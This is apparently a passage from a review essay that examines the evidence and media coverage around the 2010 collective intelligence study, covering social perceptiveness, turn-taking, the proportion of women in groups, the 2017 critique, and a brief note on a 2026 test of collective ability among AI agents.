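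Whether IQ explains the correlation between the Eyes test and c depends on how strongly IQ is related to c. If Eyes scores correlate .35 with IQ, and IQ correlates .15 with c, as in 2010, IQ would produce a correlation of only .35 × .15 = .05 between the Eyes test and c, leaving most of the observed .26 unexplained. But if IQ accounts for 80% of the variance in c, as Bates and Gupta found, its correlation with c is about .89. Under the same assumption about Eyes scores, IQ alone would then produce a correlation of .31, enough to explain the observed one without a separate effect of the Eyes test. In Bates and Gupta's combined model, the Eyes test had no effect of its own on the group factor, although it was modestly related to one of the group tests.

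Blanchard and colleagues' results are therefore especially useful, because the researchers controlled for IQ and didn't use the Eyes test. Participants saw faces whose top and bottom halves showed different emotions, and had to name the emotion in one half. The six emotions all had common names, such as anger and fear, so vocabulary should have mattered little. Social perceptiveness still predicted c, with a coefficient of .22. A short IQ test can't control for intelligence completely, but this is the best independent evidence that social perceptiveness matters in its own right.

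In 2024, Rowe and colleagues found a correlation of .27 between the Eyes test and the total group score, almost the same as the .26 in 2010. With only 29 groups, this was not significant, and its 95% interval ran from about −.11 to .58. The correlations with their two separate factors were lower, at .09 and .13, but just as imprecise. They concluded that social perceptiveness had little or no relationship with collective intelligence, but the study can't distinguish between no relationship and one considerably stronger than in 2010.

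In contrast to the 2024 study, Rowe (2018) listed social sensitivity and conversational sharing among the things that help make a group smart, in a conference poster summarizing related work. The 2024 study used data from 2016, so the poster may describe some of the same groups, in which case the conclusion depended on the analysis.

The average may also be the wrong measure. Meslec and colleagues (2016), in *The Insensitive Ruins It All*, studied 30 groups in the Netherlands and found that c depended on the score of the least perceptive member. They concluded that perceptive members can't compensate for one who lacks the skill. This is plausible, since one person who ignores or misreads the others can disrupt a discussion. But a small group's lowest score and its average tend to be correlated, and 30 groups are too few to separate their effects with much confidence.

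### Turn-taking and other group processes

Engel and colleagues measured the spread of speaking time, or of words typed, among members instead of the number of turns. Uneven communication correlated −.30 with c in groups that met in person and −.41 in text groups, though the −.30 is significant only on a one-sided test. Total communication was a stronger predictor, at .52 in person and .47 in text groups. Beyond total communication and the Eyes test, the spread of communication explained only another 5% of the variance in c for in-person groups and 2% for text groups.

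Independent studies have not found that equal turn-taking helps groups. In Rowe and colleagues' 2024 study, groups with more unequal turns did slightly better (r = .19), though the correlation was not significant. The 2010 paper reported a correlation of −.41. With about 40 groups in one study and 29 in the other, a gap that large would arise by chance less than one time in fifty, so chance is a less plausible explanation here than for Rowe and colleagues' results on social perceptiveness.

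Blanchard and colleagues also found no overall relationship. When they sorted their pairs into three types, turns were most unequal among pairs whose members were average alone but did much better together. The researchers suggest that on questions with a correct answer, it may help to let the more knowledgeable person lead. Alternatively, these pairs may have talked more, since the gap between two people's turn counts tends to grow as a conversation gets longer.

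In their pooled analysis of 22 studies, Riedl and colleagues found that the way groups collaborated was the strongest predictor of c, about twice as important as individual skill, which in turn ranked ahead of group composition. This supports the 2010 account less than it may seem to, because composition includes both social perceptiveness and the proportion of women. Collaboration can also only be observed while a group is working, so it raises the same question of cause and effect as turn-taking.

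### The proportion of women

Woolley's team has repeatedly found that groups with more women do better. In Engel and colleagues' study, the correlation with c was .41 in text groups and .20 in groups that met in person, though the second was not significant. Riedl and colleagues also found a significant relationship, which they attribute to social perceptiveness. With 1,356 groups, even a correlation of .06 would be significant, so significance alone is little guide to the relationship's size.

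In Rowe and colleagues' 2024 study of 29 groups, the correlation was −.17. The 95% interval, about −.50 to .21, is compatible with no relationship or a substantial negative one, and it narrowly excludes the .23 from 2010.

Blanchard and colleagues found two opposing effects. Pairs of women recognized emotions better than pairs of men, and this was associated with c scores .21 standard deviations higher. But with social perceptiveness, IQ, confidence and the other measures held constant, pairs of women scored .54 lower. The net difference was −.33, with a 95% interval from −.69 to .06.

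The researchers suggest that their tasks gave men a small advantage. The proportion of women correlated −.25 with scores on the numerical puzzles, but only about −.10 with those on the other two tasks. The 2010 study used a much broader set of tasks, so the proportion of women may predict better performance on some kinds of task and worse on others.

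## Press coverage and later uses of the paper

### From the press releases to the New York Times

The universities' own publicity featured women prominently from the start. MIT News and Union College (2010) opened with the same sentence, which linked a group's "tendency to cooperate effectively" to the number of women in it. The researchers had measured groups' performance on tasks, not their tendency to cooperate, and found that performance correlated with the proportion of women.

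MIT News wrote that the result implied collective intelligence should keep rising with the proportion of women in a group. Malone was more cautious, telling MIT News that the result had surprised the team and that socially skilled members help a group whatever their sex. Jeremy Gray, a Yale psychologist asked by MIT News for comment, praised the study but saw no guarantee that the pattern would hold for a jury in a death-penalty case or a board facing a hostile takeover.

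The Associated Press picked up the story, and within two weeks dozens of publications had run it. Hopkin said in *Groups with Good Social Skills Outperform the Merely Smart*, a Scientific American podcast, that members' intelligence was not a good predictor of how well a group did. She described the best teams as high in social sensitivity, and treated turn-taking and the presence of women as parts of it, although the researchers had measured the three separately. The podcast's subtitle made the stronger claim that groups that interacted best had outperformed groups whose members had higher intelligence scores, a comparison that does not appear in the paper.

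The MIT Center for Collective Intelligence's *Measuring Collective Intelligence* page lists 44 press items from September 2010 to June 2011. Eighteen of the headlines refer to women, five to social skills or sensitivity, and none to turn-taking. The Barcelona newspaper La Vanguardia ran the headline "Women have more collective intelligence", although c measures groups, not individuals. The list also includes two New York Times opinion columns from 2011, *Amy Chua Is a Wimp* (January) and *Social Science Palooza II* (March).

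In June 2011 Harvard Business Review interviewed Woolley and Malone under the headline *What Makes a Team Smarter? More Women*. Malone called the result for women preliminary, but Mind Hacks (2011) also quotes him as saying that so far, "the more women, the better". Woolley admitted to hesitating. In the passage that CBS News' *How to Make Your Team Smarter* reprints, she explained that social sensitivity accounted for part of the result, and that having socially sensitive people of either sex was what really mattered. The headline of Today's *Want a smarter team?* left out this caution and continued with "Just add women".

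Woolley, Malone and Chabris wrote about the research in a January 2015 New York Times article, *Why Some Teams Are Smarter Than Others*. It covered the 2010 experiments and a later study by Engel and colleagues that compared groups working in person with groups communicating by text. According to MIT News, the three researchers wrote that smart teams in both settings had members who communicated a lot, participated equally and were good at reading emotions.

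That list doesn't include women, but other outlets' coverage of the Times article focused mostly on them. Union College's *Why some teams are smarter than others* describes the article as one of the most popular pieces on the Times website. Two days after it appeared, The Atlantic ran a story by Derek Thompson headlined "The Secret to Smart Groups Isn't Smart People – It's Women". The text was more careful than the headline. In the passage that GenderAvenger's *#GAReads* quotes, Thompson named average social sensitivity as the most important element and offered it as the reason that teams with more women tended to do better.

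In February 2016 the New York Times Magazine published *What Google Learned From Its Quest to Build the Perfect Team*, by Charles Duhigg. The MIT Center for Collective Intelligence counts the article as coverage of its research. Duhigg also retold the 2010 experiments in his book *Smarter Faster Better*.

Google's study and the 2010 paper differed, however, on psychological safety, the feeling among members that they can take a risk in front of one another. Google ranked it first among the things that made its teams effective. In *Thomas Malone on Building Smarter Teams*, a December 2013 interview in strategy+business, Malone said he had expected it to predict c, but it did not. This may be because Google studied working teams, while Malone's groups had been together for only a few hours.

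### The message that members' IQ hardly matters

Wired's headline in 2010 was "Intelligent Individuals Don't Make Groups Smarter", and Time's began "Forget IQ". In the National Geographic article *Smarter Teams Are More Sensitive, Have More Women?*, Dell'Amore (2010) wrote that an individual's intelligence had little to do with a team's success.

The paper supports a milder claim. Members' average IQ had a small but statistically significant correlation with c. The authors called IQ "not strongly correlated" with c in the abstract but "moderately correlated" in the text. When summing up, they used average member intelligence as their example of how a group's composition affects c.

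Such small correlations are easier to judge as odds. Suppose you pick two groups at random. If the scores are normally distributed, the chance that the group with the higher average IQ also has the higher c score is

½ + arcsin(.15) ÷ π = .55,

or 55%, where .15 is the correlation between average IQ and c. The correlation for the proportion of women was .23, which gives about 57%. The two were therefore almost equally good predictors, and an editor who dismissed IQ had little reason to put women in the headline.

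The authors mostly described the result accurately. Malone said in the Harvard Business Review interview that group intelligence had "relatively little to do with individual intelligence", and in 2013 he called the correlation "not very strong". Mic's *It's Not Smart People Who Build Successful Organizations — It's Smart Women* quotes the authors' 2015 article, in which they wrote that teams with higher average IQs "didn't score much higher" than others. These statements fit the 2010 data, but not the much stronger relationship that Bates and Gupta later reported.

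Duhigg went too far when he wrote that individual intelligence "didn't correlate with team performance", in a passage from his book quoted in Rise With Drew's *What makes a great team great?*. The closest result in the paper is a correlation of .18 between average IQ and performance on each of the two criterion tasks. Neither was significant, but both were larger than the correlation of .15 that was significant in the combined sample. The experiments were too small to detect a relationship of that size reliably, so these results don't show that there is none.

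Woolley and Malone later had better evidence that c is more than the sum of members' abilities. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *How to Become the Smartest Group in the Room*, they and a colleague followed teams of management students for two months. Teams with high c scores got better marks on group assignments, although their members did no better than other students on individual ones. This finding is closer to what a manager would want to know than the result of a game of checkers, although individual assignments are not an IQ test.

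### The message that adding women makes a team smarter

Groups with more women tended to score higher in the 2010 study, but the researchers did not add women to existing groups and retest them.

Colvin (2014) made the strongest claim, telling Fortune's readers in *Women make groups smarter* that adding a man to an all-women group "makes it dumber". The Science paper reports a single correlation across all groups and no separate result for all-women ones. Woolley and Malone had also suggested otherwise in the Harvard Business Review interview, where they mentioned early evidence that performance "may flatten out at the extreme end" (quoted in Ragan's *Study*). By the end of 2013 Malone was saying that groups of mostly women with just a few men seemed to score highest, which, if right, means that adding a man to an all-women group might raise its score.

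Malone also said that groups with equal numbers of men and women had some of the lowest scores. This casts doubt on "the more women, the better", because adding women to an all-male team might not raise its score, or might even lower it, until women were in the majority. He stressed that his team had not yet done the research to settle this. Only groups with an even number of members can split evenly, so the low scores may also have been related to group size.

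Colvin himself described an experiment at Carnegie Mellon in which groups with more women did better only under some conditions. Every group elected a leader. Some groups kept theirs throughout, while the researchers told others that the leader could be changed later, which gave members a reason to compete for status. Groups with more women did better when the leader was secure, but the proportion of women made no difference when the leader could be replaced. Groups with replaceable leaders also scored far below all-women groups with a secure leader. Many workplaces resemble the second condition, since colleagues often compete for promotion.

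The researchers and the more careful journalists usually added that social sensitivity matters, not sex. CBS News took this to mean that anyone could make a team smarter by working on their own social sensitivity. But when Malone was asked in 2013 whether people can learn the skill, he said nobody knew for certain and mentioned evidence on both sides.

The qualification is also stronger than the 2010 data support, because social perceptiveness seems to explain only a small part of why groups with more women scored higher.

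### The message that equal talking time makes a team smarter

Turn-taking had the largest correlation with c in the paper, but the early headlines did not mention it. The authors did more than the press to promote it. In a 2015 New York Times article, they listed equal participation as one of three ingredients of collective intelligence. In a review for psychologists the same year, Woolley, Malone and a colleague wrote that their most important observations were that more collectively intelligent groups "communicate more and participate more equally".

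The researchers' own results do not justify giving turn-taking that much weight. The 2010 correlation was based on the number of speaking turns, and two people can take the same number of turns while one does most of the talking. Engel and colleagues did measure speaking time, but how unevenly members shared it added little to their prediction of c. Malone himself pointed out in 2013 that turn-taking was not significant when the team tested it together with the paper's other main predictors.

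Woolley also told Harvard Business Review that groups in which smart people dominated the conversation were "not very intelligent groups". The paper reports that groups did worse when speaking was less evenly shared, but not whether the people who dominated were smart. This matters when applying the finding, because a meeting in which the best-informed person talks most may go differently from one in which the most confident person does.

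The larger omission is that nobody in the 2010 experiments made groups share speaking turns equally, so a manager who rations speaking time is trying something the experiments did not test.

### Coverage of the 2017 critique

Credé and Howardson noted in their abstract that collective intelligence had received widespread attention in the media. Their critique seems to have received much less. Iowa State University, where Credé worked, publicized it in October 2017, and the World Economic Forum republished the university's story. The headline on Iowa State University's *Collective Intelligence* page was "You would not ask a firefighter to perform open-heart surgery". The Forum's version, by Hunt, was titled *We need to reconsider how we work as a team*. Neither headline mentions IQ, women or the original study, so someone who remembered "Just add women" would have had no reason to connect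 it with either of them.

The story would not have corrected that reader anyway, because it was about whether c exists and did not mention women. Credé agreed with the original researchers that groups generally perform worse when one person controls the conversation.

Hunt's account also exaggerated, in the opposite direction. She described collective intelligence as the idea that a team that does well on one task will do well on any other. Woolley and colleagues had claimed only a tendency. Credé's comparison, that a good Marine Corps fire team would not be good at surgery, relies on the same exaggeration. Few psychologists would take a brilliant physicist's inability to perform surgery as evidence against general intelligence.

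Credé had a better point about effort. At least one team in the data he reanalyzed had 10 minutes to think of uses for a brick and scored zero. The lowest brainstorming score in Study 1 was 9, so that team must have come from another sample, but it is hard to believe the team was trying. He also objected that the participants were students earning course credit or volunteers receiving a stipend. Real teams usually know one another, and they often have a leader and members with different skills. These differences are a good reason to be careful with any of the advice journalists drew from the paper.

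### Use in AI research

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Superminds Test*, borrowed the paper's idea of measuring a group's ability through set tasks and applied it to societies of AI agents, programs that act without step-by-step human direction. They posted the tasks on MoltBook, a social network with over two million agents. They tested whether the group could beat its best member, a standard the 2010 paper never set, and found that it could not. They did not compute c. Of 2,158 difficult exam questions, 98.4% received no comments, and the discussions reached the right answer to only 0.14%, while a single model working alone answered 15.7% correctly. Even when agents only had to continue a count, 35 of 50 posts received no reply. Because the agents so rarely answered one another, the experiment provides little evidence about whether a general factor would appear among agents that do work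 together.
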